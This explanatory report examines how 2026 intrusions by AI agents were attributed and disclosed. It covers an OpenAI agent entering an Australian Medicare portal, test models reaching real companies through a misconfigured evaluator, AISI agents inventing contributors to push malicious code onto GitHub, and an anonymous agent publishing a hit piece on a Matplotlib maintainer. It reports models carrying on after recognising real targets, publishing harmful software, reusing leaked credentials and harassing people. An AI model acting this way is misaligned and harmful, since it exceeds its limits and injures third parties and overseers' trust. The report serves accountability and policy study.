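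Both sides agree that the agent wrote something, but OpenAI described one small test file, while Albanese spoke of files without publicly specifying their number or content. The difference matters because an intruder who can write to a server may be able to leave a program there and return. OpenAI said it had found no evidence of deleted data or continuing access. Examining the server itself would be the strongest check. If the test file survives with a creation time that fits OpenAI's log, investigators could match two sets of records, as in the Hugging Face case.

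OpenAI found no evidence that its model had reached patient records, and Albanese said officials did not believe it had accessed personal information, though investigations were continuing. The evidence attributing the intrusion to OpenAI's model is strong, because the company volunteered an embarrassing admission and the agency found the weakness it described. The extent of the intrusion is less certain, because OpenAI had the best records and also had an interest in the incident appearing small.

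Australian officials also looked at other government sites. Albanese named three that the agent might have interacted with: those of the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, the crime statistics bureau in New South Wales and Victoria's health department. Richard Marles, the deputy prime minister, said these interactions appeared to be "entirely normal" and involved only public information. His description may be accurate about what the agent obtained from the health institute, but it leaves out the agent's failed attempt to get non-public data there.

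The New South Wales site with the bushfire data was the sixth Australian government site that OpenAI had sent a notice about. By early October, OpenAI had notified more than 100 organisations worldwide. It says it prefers to notify when its models' activity exposes a possible weakness, even if the information may have been public anyway, so six notices do not necessarily mean six break-ins.

### An email to a public inbox

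Albanese told Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, that the company had taken "way too long" to inform the government, and he called the way it did so unacceptable. Kobie (2026), in *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’*, reports that OpenAI had written to a public-facing disclosures mailbox instead of contacting the government directly. Andrew Charlton, the assistant minister for science, technology and the digital economy, said that incident reports should be timely, complete and correctly addressed, and that OpenAI's had fallen short.

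OpenAI said its models had been looking up answers to questions about Australia and "took actions we did not intend". It said it had learned of the breach only in August, had notified the organisations concerned and was giving them technical information. Altman acknowledged problems with the company's protocols, according to a BBC account relayed in Știrile ProTV's *Premierul Australiei vrea sancțiuni penale pentru companiile de IA care încalcă regulile*.

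OpenAI reported a break-in by its own agent to a shared inbox, where a message about a "security vulnerability" was unlikely to reach a minister quickly. The choice had some justification, because agencies set up such addresses so that outsiders can report weaknesses, and security researchers use them routinely. OpenAI's email also offered a briefing and supporting evidence. It arrived at 2.42 on a Thursday morning. Staff found it at 2.12 the following afternoon, during a daily check of the inbox, and a weekend passed before they began to test the weakness.

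OpenAI also had better ways to tell the Australian government. Head Topics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties* reports that Marles met Altman about a week before the government received formal notice. OpenAI's security team had documented the intrusion about three weeks before that meeting, although it is unclear whether Altman knew. On 5 September, after the researchers' report on the wiki, OpenAI promised to publish a framework for reporting misaligned behaviour by its models, but it had still not told Australia about the Medicare intrusion.

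The volume of logs can explain why OpenAI took until August to find the intrusion. It does little to explain the delay over the following month, when the security team had already recorded the incident. OpenAI handled the bushfire case much faster, informing the state government and the ASD after a 48-hour review.

Services Australia has its own history of late notices. iTnews' *Services Australia may get powers to rein in data breach exposure* describes a federal audit of 165 data breaches the agency had reported to the privacy regulator. In 117 of them (71%), the agency took 50 days or more to report the breach after becoming aware of it. Those cases involved different risks, often stolen login details, so the comparison does not excuse OpenAI. The audit is also relevant to evidence gathering because, according to the agency's own plans, it has no legal authority to make third parties share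 information about a breach affecting credentials it issued. This gap already existed for companies inside Australia.

### The rapid review and the planned law

The Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet (PM&C) led a rapid review of "Australian Government arrangements for an AI-driven cyber incident", as PM&C's *Terms of Reference* put it. The review looked at the government's weaknesses as well as the company's. Head Topics' *Australia AI Security Review Mandates Incident Reporting and Local Datacenters* reports that security at the agency fell short of current best practice. The minister responsible, Katy Gallagher, had already asked for the old portal's data to be moved to the government's newer platform. In late September the government also ordered all departments to check their outdated systems urgently.

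On 10 November Albanese accepted all 18 recommendations. They include mandatory reporting, within a time limit, of breaches and other harms that AI systems cause, with some protection from penalties for companies that report promptly. A new AI safety regulator would test models independently and could impose significant penalties. Computertrends' *Austrálie zpřísňuje dohled nad umělou inteligencí po průniku agenta OpenAI* adds that the rules would require assessments of open models. Incident reports would help less with open models, since their developers usually have no logs of their use.

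None of this yet requires a company to report anything. EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) notes that the review recommends that officials consider reporting rules but sets no start date. In September Charlton expected a bill by the end of 2026 and passage early in 2027. By November the government planned to introduce it in 2027, according to a Reuters report in The Standard, *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach*. National AI standards due by the end of 2026 are supposed to set out how companies should notify the government, but the length of the reporting period remains unclear. OpenAI and Anthropic, a rival US developer, told parliament in October that they would welcome a reporting law and acknowledged that notification was currently voluntary.

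Australia is also considering criminal penalties. The federal police said they had not opened an investigation into the Medicare case because nobody had formally reported a crime, and OpenAI is not expected to face consequences. Government sources had thought from the start that the company had probably not broken Australian law. Hacking offences generally depend on what a person knew or intended, and there is no evidence that anybody at OpenAI told the agent to break in. The review therefore suggests a failure-to-prevent offence, which would apply when a company's model does harm that the company had not taken reasonable steps to stop. Prosecutors would still have to prove which company developed the model, but they could then focus on its precautions instead of looking for a person who gave the order. Two departments and the federal police still have to work out the details.

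A reporting deadline that starts when a company becomes aware of an incident could have removed most of the 29 days between OpenAI's internal record and its email, but none of the 54 days before the record. The proposed protection for prompt reports is meant to encourage disclosure, which makes sense when the victim has noticed nothing, though it may also spare a company that was careless in the first place. Neither measure helps unless the company keeps its logs and searches them, since a developer that had already deleted its records from June would have had nothing to report.

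## Test intrusions involving evaluators: who counts as the origin

OpenAI had both trained and run the agents that entered Hugging Face and the Medicare portal. In another group of 2026 intrusions, one organisation had trained the model and an outside evaluator had built the test environment. Most of these cases involve Irregular, an Israeli company founded in 2023 that tests models for developers before release. Models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Google reached the internet during tests in its environment and entered the systems of real organisations. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, had similar trouble in its own tests. In all these cases the developers or evaluators have said whose models acted, but it is harder to say which organisation the intrusions came from.

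### One test environment, four developers

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (30 July 2026) confirms that Irregular hosted the environment in all three cases. Each test was a capture-the-flag exercise, in which a model has to find secret information hidden in a simulated network. Anthropic's prompt told its model, Claude, that it was in a simulation without internet access, but the machines were online. Anthropic attributes this to "a misunderstanding between us and our evaluation partner" but does not say who misunderstood what.

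Anthropic searched 141,006 test runs and found six in which Claude had entered real systems. In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 broke into a real company that happened to have the same name as the fictional target, and reached a database holding several hundred rows of real data. In all four, it recognised that the company was real and carried on. Claude Mythos 5 published harmful software in a public registry, and 15 real systems ran it. One belonged to a security company, and the model then entered other systems at that company. An unreleased research model broke into a third company's application but stopped when it concluded that the target was real. Anthropic counts three victim organisations and does not say who owned the other 14 systems that ran the software.

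Anthropic began its search on 23 July, two days after OpenAI admitted responsibility for the Hugging Face intrusion, and found all three cases by the next day. On 27 July it notified Irregular and the victims, though it had trouble reaching one of them. The two it reached had not noticed the intrusions. The earliest of the three dated from April, so the open connection had gone undetected for about three months. In September Anthropic reported a fourth intrusion, from January, by an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. The first search had missed a set of transcripts, which staff found in August while gathering records for METR.

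Anthropic's warning led to the discovery of the other developers' cases. On 29 July Irregular told OpenAI that an OpenAI model had also broken into a real website, which OpenAI (2026) disclosed on 4 August. Meta also learned of its case from Irregular, according to Globes' *Israeli AI testing startup makes CNBC headlines*. On 5 August Meta blamed "a misconfiguration by Irregular" in a statement reported by CNN and quoted in Willison's *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (2026). Meta said its model had exploited a weakness at another company. Mann's *A Meta AI Model Hacked Another Company During Cybersecurity Testing* adds, citing an unnamed source, that the model, Muse Spark 1.1, changed the company's internal systems. Meta promised a full report once it had the facts.

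On 18 September, Google confirmed a Wall Street Journal report that its Gemini model had entered three companies' systems in May. ETV Bharat's *Google Confirms Gemini AI Hacked Three Companies During Cybersecurity Test* (2026) reports that Google saw no need to announce the intrusions because its safety checks had worked as intended. Google says Gemini stopped in all three cases, but it had already entered the companies' systems. The Business Times' *Google joins OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta in disclosing AI hacks* quotes Google as saying that it notified authorities and "ensured the three entities were made aware", so it is unclear who contacted the companies.

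| Case | Who ran the test | Why the model had internet access | Who discovered the intrusion | Who told the victims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, from April | Anthropic, in Irregular's environment | A "misunderstanding" between the two | Anthropic | Anthropic |
| OpenAI, date not given | Irregular | A faulty set-up at Irregular | Irregular, after Anthropic's warning | Unclear |
| Meta, date not given | Irregular | A faulty set-up at Irregular | Irregular, after Anthropic's warning | Unclear |
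| Google, May | Irregular | A faulty set-up at Irregular | Irregular, after Anthropic's warning | Google, directly or through others |
| AISI, 25–28 July | AISI | AISI allowed it deliberately | AISI's security team | AISI, partly with GitHub's help |

The origin is least clear in Anthropic's own row. Anthropic wrote the prompt, held the transcripts and stopped the runs, so it was at least a joint operator. Irregular supplied the simulated network and chose the fictional company's name.

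Hindustan Times' *Gemini hacked 3 AI companies during testing by cybersecurity firm* places Irregular in Tel Aviv, but neither Anthropic's account nor OpenAI's gives the location of the test machines. Israel and the United States are both jurisdictions of origin, and any third country that hosted the machines would be one too.

### Irregular's account of the fault

Dan Lahav, Irregular's chief executive, accepted much of the blame in November. In Bloomberg's *Firm Tied to Some OpenAI, Anthropic AI Hacks Blames ‘Error’*, he attributes the intrusions to human error and time pressure, and says his company had not set up the isolation controls as intended. He also says the problem "was solved during the same day where everything happened". That can only refer to the day Irregular learned of the fault, because the intrusions in its environment had begun by April.

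Irregular had mixed interests in making this admission. Its customers are the developers, and blaming a faulty set-up spares them harder questions about how their models behaved. Lahav has released few technical details that would let anyone test this explanation, and the 11,000-word essay he published in August did not address what had gone wrong.

Irregular has been just as unwilling to say how many cases there were. Martin (2026), in *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more*, asked the company on 7 August whether the fault had affected other clients, and a spokesperson would not go into details. Irregular later said it had already told all the developers concerned in late July, so it presumably knew about Google when Martin asked. The public had to wait another six weeks to find out. An evaluator that works for several developers can be the only party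 that can see that separate intrusions share a cause, but it may owe each of them confidentiality.

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each describe a case in which the fictional target shared its name with a real organisation. If Irregular had reused one scenario, all three developers' models could have targeted the same company. This is only a possibility, because none of the developers has named its victim. In the company's logs, the visits might have looked like the work of one persistent intruder, and the company would have needed the test records to tell them apart.

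### The UK institute's tests

AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes 122 runs in which seven models tried to break into simulated networks. AISI gave the agents internet access so that they could download tools, as a human attacker would. It also switched off the developers' cyber classifiers, filters that normally block dangerous requests. In 10 runs between 25 and 28 July, agents took 19 actions against real people and organisations without AISI's approval.

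In the most serious sequence, an agent running on Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a public software project on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. It invented several people to pressure the maintainer to accept the change, but the maintainer refused. AISI found no resulting real-world harm, though it says only human vigilance prevented it in several cases.

The agent used an anonymity network, which disguises where traffic comes from. That would have hampered anyone at GitHub who tried to trace the traffic, but it also made the traffic unusual enough that AISI's security staff noticed it on the morning of 28 July and stopped every run within an hour. The episode lasted about three days, compared with roughly three months for the open connection at Irregular. Nobody at AISI was watching the tests as they ran, so the difference came from general monitoring of outgoing traffic.

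An outsider could have had trouble telling which model did what. One agent left accounts and instructions on GitHub for other agents to reuse, and later agents found them. OpenAI says that its GPT-5.6 Sol picked up a credential that another developer's agent had left in public. That agent was almost certainly Mythos 5, because AISI recorded no unsanctioned actions by any third model. GitHub's records would have shown a single account used by both companies' models, and only AISI's transcripts could show which model took each action.

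AISI shared the evidence across borders voluntarily. It told OpenAI on 3 August, six days after stopping the runs, and published its findings the next day. Before publishing, it worked with GitHub to remove what the agents had left behind and to notify the users they had contacted. It also released a technical report, which Pinsent Masons says is 35 pages long. However, AISI was investigating itself, and it was still settling the scope of an independent review by METR when it published.

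### What the rule on state organs implies for the UK

AISI is part of the British government and was doing its official work, so it would ordinarily count as a state organ. The law treats a state organ's conduct as the state's own, even when the organ exceeds its authority. If the law also treats an AI agent as an instrument of whoever runs it, the attempt on the software project was an act of the United Kingdom, even though American companies had trained the models.

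AISI staff chose the task, opened the connection and switched off the filters, and those decisions are their conduct under any interpretation of the rule. The UK could still argue that the rule does not cover software that goes beyond its task, and that the agents' actions were an accident and not part of the UK's conduct.

Even if the act was the UK's own, it may not have been unlawful, because governments disagree about whether a minor intrusion into foreign computers breaches international law, and the most serious attempts here failed. The rule also doesn't cover motive. Someone who had traced the invented contributors to a British government network would have correctly identified the machine, the operator and the state, but could still have wrongly concluded that British intelligence was trying to plant code in public software.

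The fact that Anthropic and OpenAI are American does not make the United States responsible. They are private companies, and nothing suggests that the US government directed the tests. For the same reason, Irregular's mistake is not attributable to Israel. If AISI had hired Irregular to run the July tests, attribution to the UK would have been harder, because the UK could have replied that it had only ordered attacks on a simulation. GitHub and the maintainer could not bring a claim under these rules, which govern disputes between states, and would have to rely on national law.

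### Developer, evaluator or controller of the network

The best reason to name the developer as the origin is that models behaved differently under similar conditions. AISI's figures imply that Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in 9 of its 43 runs (21%) and GPT-5.6 Sol in 1 of 35 (3%). The other five models took none in their 44 runs. In Irregular's environment, Opus 4.7 continued after recognising a real company, whereas Anthropic's research model and, by Google's account, Gemini stopped. Only the developer can train a model to stop. Developers also gave the evaluators versions without the usual safeguards.

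These comparisons are suggestive at most. AISI's runs were not independent, since some agents reused what others had left behind. In several runs, a faulty prompt also led the agent to believe that it could not solve the task within its limits. A model may also have behaved well only because it was less capable. Anthropic warns against reading much into three isolated incidents.

It treats its cases as closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the model's alignment, meaning its tendency to act as its developer intends. Claude's instructions were to break in and find the flag, with no limits on where it could look. On that view, the US guidance on control incidents, which concerns agents that go beyond their task, applies only loosely to the intrusions. The argument is weaker for the Opus 4.7 runs. A person hired to test a simulated company's locks who realizes he is in a real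 office has some duty to leave, even if his instructions don't mention it.

Treating the evaluator as the origin explains why four developers with separately trained models had the same kind of accident. Irregular calls it the same fault, and correcting its environment removed the cause for all of them at once. An evaluator also decides what the model is supposed to attack. AISI, for example, meant its agents to attack only the simulated networks, but it had not told them what they could and could not do on the internet. However, the developers had chosen Irregular and could have checked its work. Anthropic concedes that either company could have tested the connections beforehand or watched the logs. It says it is approaching the fixes "as if the responsibility were ours alone", which is a promise about repairs and not an admission of legal liability.

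A third possibility is that the origin is whoever controlled the network. That party can block a connection without predicting what a model will do or believe, and a victim who traces a network address will usually find that party first. But more than one party can have control. A company that rents out servers can also disconnect them, as Modal could have done in the Hugging Face case, and it would be odd to call that company the origin of a test it knew nothing about.

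The operator is the most useful of these for an investigator to identify, because it set the task and probably holds the transcripts. The operator was clearly AISI in the UK case and Irregular in OpenAI's Irregular case, while Anthropic and Irregular shared the role in Anthropic's. Once investigators know the operator, they can ask what the developer approved and who left the connection open, and the answers should determine how responsibility is divided. Naming only the developer would have hidden the fault that four companies had in common, and naming only Irregular would have hidden Opus 4.7's decision to continue.

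How a court would divide the cost is unsettled. Much would depend on contracts that are not public, and on whether the parties had agreed in writing who would isolate the machines and who would check that this was done. OpenAI said in August that it would review how it agrees with evaluators on matters such as internet access, monitoring, when to stop a test and how to report incidents.

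## The agent that attacked a software maintainer: an operator who stayed anonymous

Each intrusion described so far led back to an organisation that could answer questions about it. A private individual ran the agent that attacked a software maintainer in February 2026, and nobody has publicly named that person.

The agent, which called itself MJ Rathbun, had offered a small speed improvement to Matplotlib, a free software library for drawing charts that is downloaded about 130 million times a month. Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer, rejected the code. Matplotlib requires the involvement of a human who understands each change, and he had set this task aside for beginners. The agent then researched him online and published a 1,100-word post accusing him of prejudice against AI. On 12 February, Shambaugh described the attack in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (2026) and asked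 whoever had deployed the agent to contact him. He later wrote that about a quarter of the online comments he had seen took the agent's side.

### What the public record revealed

The agent had submitted its code from a GitHub account named crabby-rathbun. Willison (2026) noticed that the account's profile had a row of crustacean emoji, which suggested that the agent ran on OpenClaw, a free program formerly called Clawdbot. OpenClaw runs an agent on the user's own computer and lets it act online with little supervision. A reader of Shambaugh's blog traced the profile picture to Mary Jane Rathbun, a zoologist who studied crustaceans and died in 1943. These clues helped identify the software, but by then it was on hundreds of thousands of personal computers.

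Another reader, Robert Lehmann, showed Shambaugh how to extract the account's activity from GitHub. The account had been active at regular intervals, day and night, for 59 hours from Tuesday evening to Friday morning, and it published the attack eight hours in. No person works like that, so software was almost certainly running the account.

The same data were little help in identifying the operator's country. Shambaugh plotted the agent's activity by time of day, but much of it was a response to other people, and he thought the pattern mostly reflected when American users were awake. In the indictment of the five Chinese officers, inactive hours had pointed to Shanghai because the officers set their own schedule.

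The account did not reveal which model the agent used either. OpenClaw works with both commercial and downloadable models, and identifying an unknown model from its writing is a separate technical problem. One commenter guessed from the emotional tone that it was a Chinese open model, but offered no other evidence. *Incident 1373* in the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harms involving AI, lists both the operator and the model as unidentified.

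Shambaugh said it was impossible in practice to find out whose computer the agent was running on, which was true for a member of the public. GitHub had a better chance, because a platform can record the network addresses from which someone uses an account. A court could have ordered GitHub to hand over its records, which might have led to a home internet connection or a hosting company with a customer's payment details, but might have led nowhere if the operator had used a throwaway email address and a relay. Shambaugh asked GitHub to preserve the account as a public record, but he doesn't mention in his posts any attempt to obtain its login data.

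### What the operator's statement added

The operator came forward six days after the attack but stayed anonymous. Shambaugh published the operator's statement in his fourth post on the case, and the AI Incident Database's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (2026) contains a full copy.

The operator called the project a "social experiment" to see whether an agent could contribute to scientific software. The agent had its own accounts and ran on an isolated virtual machine. Its job was to find bugs, submit fixes and blog about the work, and it set most of its own schedule. The operator claimed to have sent it only brief messages, such as "you respond, dont ask me".

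The operator had also switched the agent between models from several providers, so that no single company could see everything it did. Even with the providers' account records, an investigator would have had to approach several companies and piece the activity together.

The statement included the agent's "soul document", a text file that sets an OpenClaw agent's personality. It described the agent as a "scientific programming God" and included instructions not to stand down and to champion free speech, but no instruction to attack anyone. Because OpenClaw agents can edit their own soul documents, the operator did not know when those two instructions were added or changed. The file mentioned the US First Amendment, which might suggest an American author, though anyone could have written it. Shambaugh found other clues to the operator's location and background but kept them private to avoid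 starting a witch hunt.

To guard against impostors, Shambaugh had asked anyone claiming to be the operator to send him a unique key and then post it from one of the agent's accounts. The person who came forward could publish on the agent's blog, which is good evidence that they controlled it but does not confirm their account of what happened in February. Their statement is also garbled at the most important point. Between denials that they had ordered the attack or read it beforehand, the operator wrote "I did tell it what to say or how to respond", probably leaving out the word "not".

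### Whether a human wrote or ordered the attack

Shambaugh estimated a 75% chance that the agent acted without instructions to attack him, a 20% chance that the operator directed or approved the attack, and a 5% chance that a person posing as an AI wrote it.

A Tsinghua University study gives the last possibility some support. It estimated that humans posing as bots produced 54% of the activity on Moltbook, a social network for agents. But the evidence from GitHub counts heavily against it. The agent researched Shambaugh and published long posts faster than a person could have by hand. Its writing also differed from the operator's, which had spelling mistakes and the curved apostrophes that word processors insert, rather than the straight ones in the agent's posts.

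None of this rules out the possibility that a human ordered the attack. An operator could have typed "hit back at him" at any time during the 59 hours, and the agent would have researched and written just as quickly. Daniel Feenberg argued in a comment on Schneier's *Malicious AI* (2026) that without the prompt, nobody can know that the agent was autonomous. The soul document is weak evidence either way. The version in the operator's statement matches the one the agent posted, except for several missing lines at the end, but the operator controlled both accounts, so the match adds little. The agent's own comments are no more reliable, since in one it suggested both that an operator had guided it and that it had deployed itself.

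The operator admitted replying "you should act more professional" when the agent reported the criticism, so someone was paying attention at least after the attack, and left the agent running for days. Sceptics cited in Financial Express' *It got rejected. Then it wrote a hit piece* argued that the agent's later apology also showed somebody was monitoring it, but the apology alone proves little because the agent could read the criticism on GitHub itself.

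Shambaugh's best arguments that the agent acted on its own do not depend on the operator's honesty. The agent attacked nobody else, which would be odd if a troll were directing it, and there was little reason to expect the post to attract attention. A cryptocurrency named after the agent appeared within two hours of the story going viral, which suggests a profit motive, but he thinks opportunists created it. The agent more likely acted on its own than on an order, but the evidence distinguishing the two is weaker than odds of 75 to 20 suggest. The best evidence would be the full message history and every earlier version of the soul document. Without them, outsiders cannot tell whether this was a control incident or deliberate harassment.

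### Identifiers and registries

Shambaugh called for rules that would identify agents, trace their owners and make operators liable. *How to Count AIs* (2026) separates "thin" identification, which connects an AI's actions to a human, from "thick" identification, which distinguishes one AI from another. The agent's GitHub account name already provided much of the thick identification. Readers could follow MJ Rathbun from post to post even while the operator was changing the model behind it, but they could not connect its actions to a human.

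*IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) proposes giving each running instance of an AI system an identifier, much as a registration number distinguishes one Boeing 747 from another. Anyone dealing with the instance could then look up information such as whom to contact if it malfunctions. In a version the paper explores, the deployer, the party that puts the system into use, would issue the identifier. MJ Rathbun's deployer was the anonymous operator, who could have entered a false name. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) discusses a possible remedy called "identity binding", which links an agent or its actions to a legal identity.

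A registry could link each agent to its operator the way a vehicle registry links number plates to owners. Any witness can read a plate, but only certain people may look up the owner. Agents are harder to register than vehicles because they can split, merge and produce identical copies. Under a workshop proposal published by AI Frontiers, identifiers would track an agent's ancestry and permissions, whether it exists for 20 milliseconds or 20 years. No public office could process an application for every short-lived copy, so it would be more practical to register the operator once and let the operator's software issue an identifier to each copy.

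US legislators have begun to consider such a system. Senator Mark Warner released the AI AGENT Act as a discussion draft on 29 June (Goodman, 2026, *Senator Warner Makes a First Foray Into Agentic AI Regulation*). According to Davis Wright Tremaine (2026), the bill, S. 5051, would have NIST identify open protocols for verifying an agent's identity, registration status and actions, or develop standards where none exist. An agent certified by a recognised private body would be presumed to comply with the law, though an opponent could rebut that presumption. This would encourage companies to take part, but a hobbyist who wants to stay anonymous would gain little from it.

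### Signed requests and platform logs

Signed requests would let a website check which agent, or which company's agents, it is dealing with. The operator or hosting company creates a pair of linked cryptographic keys, publishes one and keeps the other private. Software signs each request with the private key, and the website checks the signature against the published key. A valid signature shows that the sender had the private key, but it doesn't show who the sender is unless an issuer has verified the key's owner.

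In 2024, the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which maintains many of the internet's technical standards, published a general method for signing web requests. One of its working groups has been adapting the method for bots. In early 2026, NIST asked for comments on applying existing identity standards to software agents. Neither effort requires operators to use a signature.

Signatures would have added little in Shambaugh's case, because GitHub already knew which account had sent each change. They would be more useful on a site like the Medicare portal, where visitors needed no account. If a request had carried OpenAI's signature, Services Australia would have known whom to call. But someone who stole the private key could make its owner look responsible, and the agents that entered Hugging Face had readily used other people's leaked credentials.

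Platform logs require no new identifier. A platform such as GitHub could keep, for a fixed period, an account's login addresses, password changes and a dated record of its actions. These records might identify who ran MJ Rathbun, but they might not show whether that person ordered the attack, because they would not contain the private messages between operator and agent.

| Remedy | Who issues the identifier | Who could unmask the operator for a foreign victim | How someone running an open model could avoid it |
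|---|---|---|---|
| Agent identifier | The deployer or a certifying body | The issuer, by choice or on a local court's order | Remove the identifier from the software |
| Signed requests | The operator or hosting company, which creates the keys | Whoever verified the key's owner | Send unsigned requests |
| Registry | A public agency or an approved private body | The registry, under its own country's law | Never register |
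| Platform logs | The platform, through its account names | The platform, usually on a local court's order | Use a throwaway account and a relay |

An open-weight (downloadable) model can run without any of these. The software that sends the model's web requests would have to add the identifier, and an operator can edit free software such as OpenClaw. A commercial provider could refuse to serve an unregistered agent, but nobody can refuse when the model runs on the operator's own computer. Websites could reject agents without identifiers, but an agent could then pretend to be a person. MJ Rathbun openly presented itself as an AI, and such a rule would have given it a reason to stop doing so.

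### Who may lift the anonymity

GitHub is an American company, and American courts often demand a substantial case before ordering a company to identify a user. In *Dendrite v. Doe* (2001), a New Jersey appeals court required a company seeking an anonymous critic's name to try to notify the critic and to produce evidence for its claim. The court would then weigh that claim against the right to speak anonymously. Shambaugh considers the post defamatory, but calling someone insecure or prejudiced may count as opinion, which US law protects. The details he says the agent invented might support a stronger claim.

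A victim abroad can ask a US federal court to order a company in the US to provide evidence for a foreign case. If the decisive record were in a Portuguese registry, an American victim would need help from Portugal's courts. Victims could use a system of identifiers to find the right registry, but the system would not give their own courts power over that registry.

Critics of registration can object that it would give governments a list of who runs which agent, which could endanger a dissident who uses an agent to publish criticism. In response, a registry could show the public only a pseudonym and release the name on a court's order. AI Frontiers' proposal would also limit the data that identifiers collect and set rules on who may use it. These protections depend on the courts and the registry that apply them. An issuer in a freer country could refuse requests from the dissident's government,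 but harassers would also choose an issuer that refuses every request. If websites then stopped accepting that issuer's identifiers, they would shut out the dissident too.

A permanent identifier would also let websites combine their records of what a person's agent reads and buys. Giving the agent a different identifier on each site would prevent this, as long as the issuer kept private which identifiers belonged to the same agent. But victims on two sites could then no longer see that the same agent had harmed them both.

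Enforcement raises the hardest privacy problem. To stop agents from passing as people, websites might have to make people prove they are human, which would reduce everyone's anonymity. Chan, Kolt and colleagues think identifiers are most warranted where an AI system could have a large effect, such as when it makes payments or contacts real people. Limiting the checks to such actions would exempt ordinary browsing but still cover much harmless activity, since submitting code to a volunteer also means contacting a real person.

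Shambaugh had promised that the operator could contact him anonymously, which may well have encouraged them to come forward. The operator gave him the soul document and a description of the set-up, but because they stayed anonymous, he could not hold them responsible if either was false.

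## Anthropic's accusations against Chinese actors: evidence from user accounts

MJ Rathbun's operator stayed hidden from the public, but anyone who uses a commercial model leaves account records with the company that sells it. Anthropic has relied on such records to accuse Chinese organisations. In November 2025 it said that a Chinese state-sponsored group, which it calls GTG-1002, had used Claude for espionage. In February 2026 it accused three Chinese AI developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of using thousands of false accounts for distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another.

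An accusation like this can involve inferring that a set of accounts belongs together, that a particular organisation runs them, and that a state directs that organisation. Anthropic has published a fair amount about how it connected accounts to the three developers, but almost nothing about how it connected GTG-1002 to the Chinese state.

### What a provider can see

A customer who signs up for an AI service usually gives a name, an email address and payment details, and sometimes a phone number. Like any website, the provider logs each request's time, network address and other metadata, such as the version of the software that sent the request. Unless a contract prevents it, the provider can also keep the prompts and the model's replies.

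Evidence from user accounts can mislead. Users can give false names and pay with stolen cards, and thousands of customers may share one relay's IP address. Users can also lie in their prompts, as GTG-1002's operators did when they told Claude that they worked for legitimate security companies and were testing defences.

Investigators look for features that several accounts share but unrelated customers would not. Suppose an analyst notices an account that has sent one long prompt thousands of times, then finds 300 other accounts using the same prompt. They might have copied it from a public tutorial. But if 200 of them pay with the same six cards, and they all stop and restart within the same second, one party almost certainly controls those 200.

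The analyst still doesn't know who that party is. To find out, she needs to link the accounts to something outside them, such as a network address registered to a company or a username that an employee also uses on a public profile. If the customer bought access to the model through a cloud company, that company may hold the registration and payment details.

### How Anthropic connected accounts to three developers

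In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic alleges that Chinese developers used about 24,000 false accounts for more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China, or to Chinese companies' subsidiaries elsewhere, so the developers allegedly went through resellers. Anthropic says it attributed each campaign to a specific developer "with high confidence", using network addresses, request metadata and signs of shared infrastructure. In some cases, other companies had seen the same activity on their own platforms.

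| Accused developer | Exchanges | Published evidence linking the accounts | Published evidence identifying the developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Identical traffic patterns, shared payment methods, coordinated timing | Metadata that led to specific researchers |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | No separate details; hundreds of accounts of various types | Metadata that matched senior employees' public profiles |
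| MiniMax | Over 13 million | No separate details | Metadata, infrastructure, and timing that fitted its public product plans |

The metadata is the most persuasive evidence because it leads to people whose employer is known. Anthropic has not published it or said which fields it used, so outsiders can't tell how strong the match was. A rare username that appears both in a request and on an employee's profile would be a strong match, while a common first name would be a weak one.

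Even a good match between an account and an employee doesn't show that the employer ordered the work. A script sending one request per second would produce 150,000 exchanges in less than two days, so one or two DeepSeek researchers could have done it without asking anyone, though the shared payments and coordinated traffic suggest a more organised effort. A lone enthusiast is much less likely in MiniMax's case, because the alleged 13 million exchanges would take about five months at the same rate. But a contractor collecting training data for MiniMax could have left similar traces.

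The prompts suggest what the accounts were for. An approximate example from Anthropic asks Claude to act as an expert data analyst and show its complete reasoning. Thousands of honest customers might write something similar, but Anthropic became suspicious because variations arrived tens of thousands of times, from hundreds of coordinated accounts, all aimed at the same narrow ability. The accounts it attributes to DeepSeek also asked for acceptable alternatives to politically sensitive questions about dissidents and Communist Party leaders. Anthropic thinks DeepSeek wanted to train its own models to avoid such subjects. That aim would fit any developer serving the Chinese market, so these requests are better evidence of which country the accounts' users came from than of which company they worked for.

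Anthropic found the MiniMax campaign while it was still running. When Anthropic released a new Claude model, the campaign's accounts moved nearly half their traffic to it within 24 hours. Somebody was evidently managing the accounts closely, though ordinary customers also switch quickly to new models. The campaign's timing matched MiniMax's product plans, which helps corroborate the attribution but would be weak evidence alone, since AI developers release models often.

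The number of accounts is harder to interpret than the number of exchanges. Anthropic describes one reseller network that ran more than 20,000 false accounts at once and mixed distillation requests with those of unrelated customers. If a developer had sent only a tenth of such a network's traffic, counting every account as the developer's would exaggerate its share tenfold. Anthropic does not explain how it separated the two kinds of traffic. The 24,000 accounts may therefore include many that the three developers shared with other customers and did not control.

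Anthropic's account records can show that somebody collected Claude's answers, but they don't cover what happens after the answers leave its servers. Showing that a developer trained a model on the answers would require tests on that model.

Anthropic made a similar accusation against Alibaba in June 2026, in a letter to US senators and White House officials. *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of 'illicitly' accessing Claude AI model* (Eastland) reports Anthropic's claim that "operators linked to" Alibaba's Qwen laboratory had used almost 25,000 false accounts for 28.8 million exchanges. "Linked to" could cover a supplier, so this is a weaker claim than saying Alibaba ran the accounts. *Anthropic accuses China's Alibaba of stealing Claude's AI capabilities* (Kundu, 2026) dates the activity from 22 April to 5 June, an average of about 640,000 exchanges a day.

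### GTG-1002 and the claim of state sponsorship

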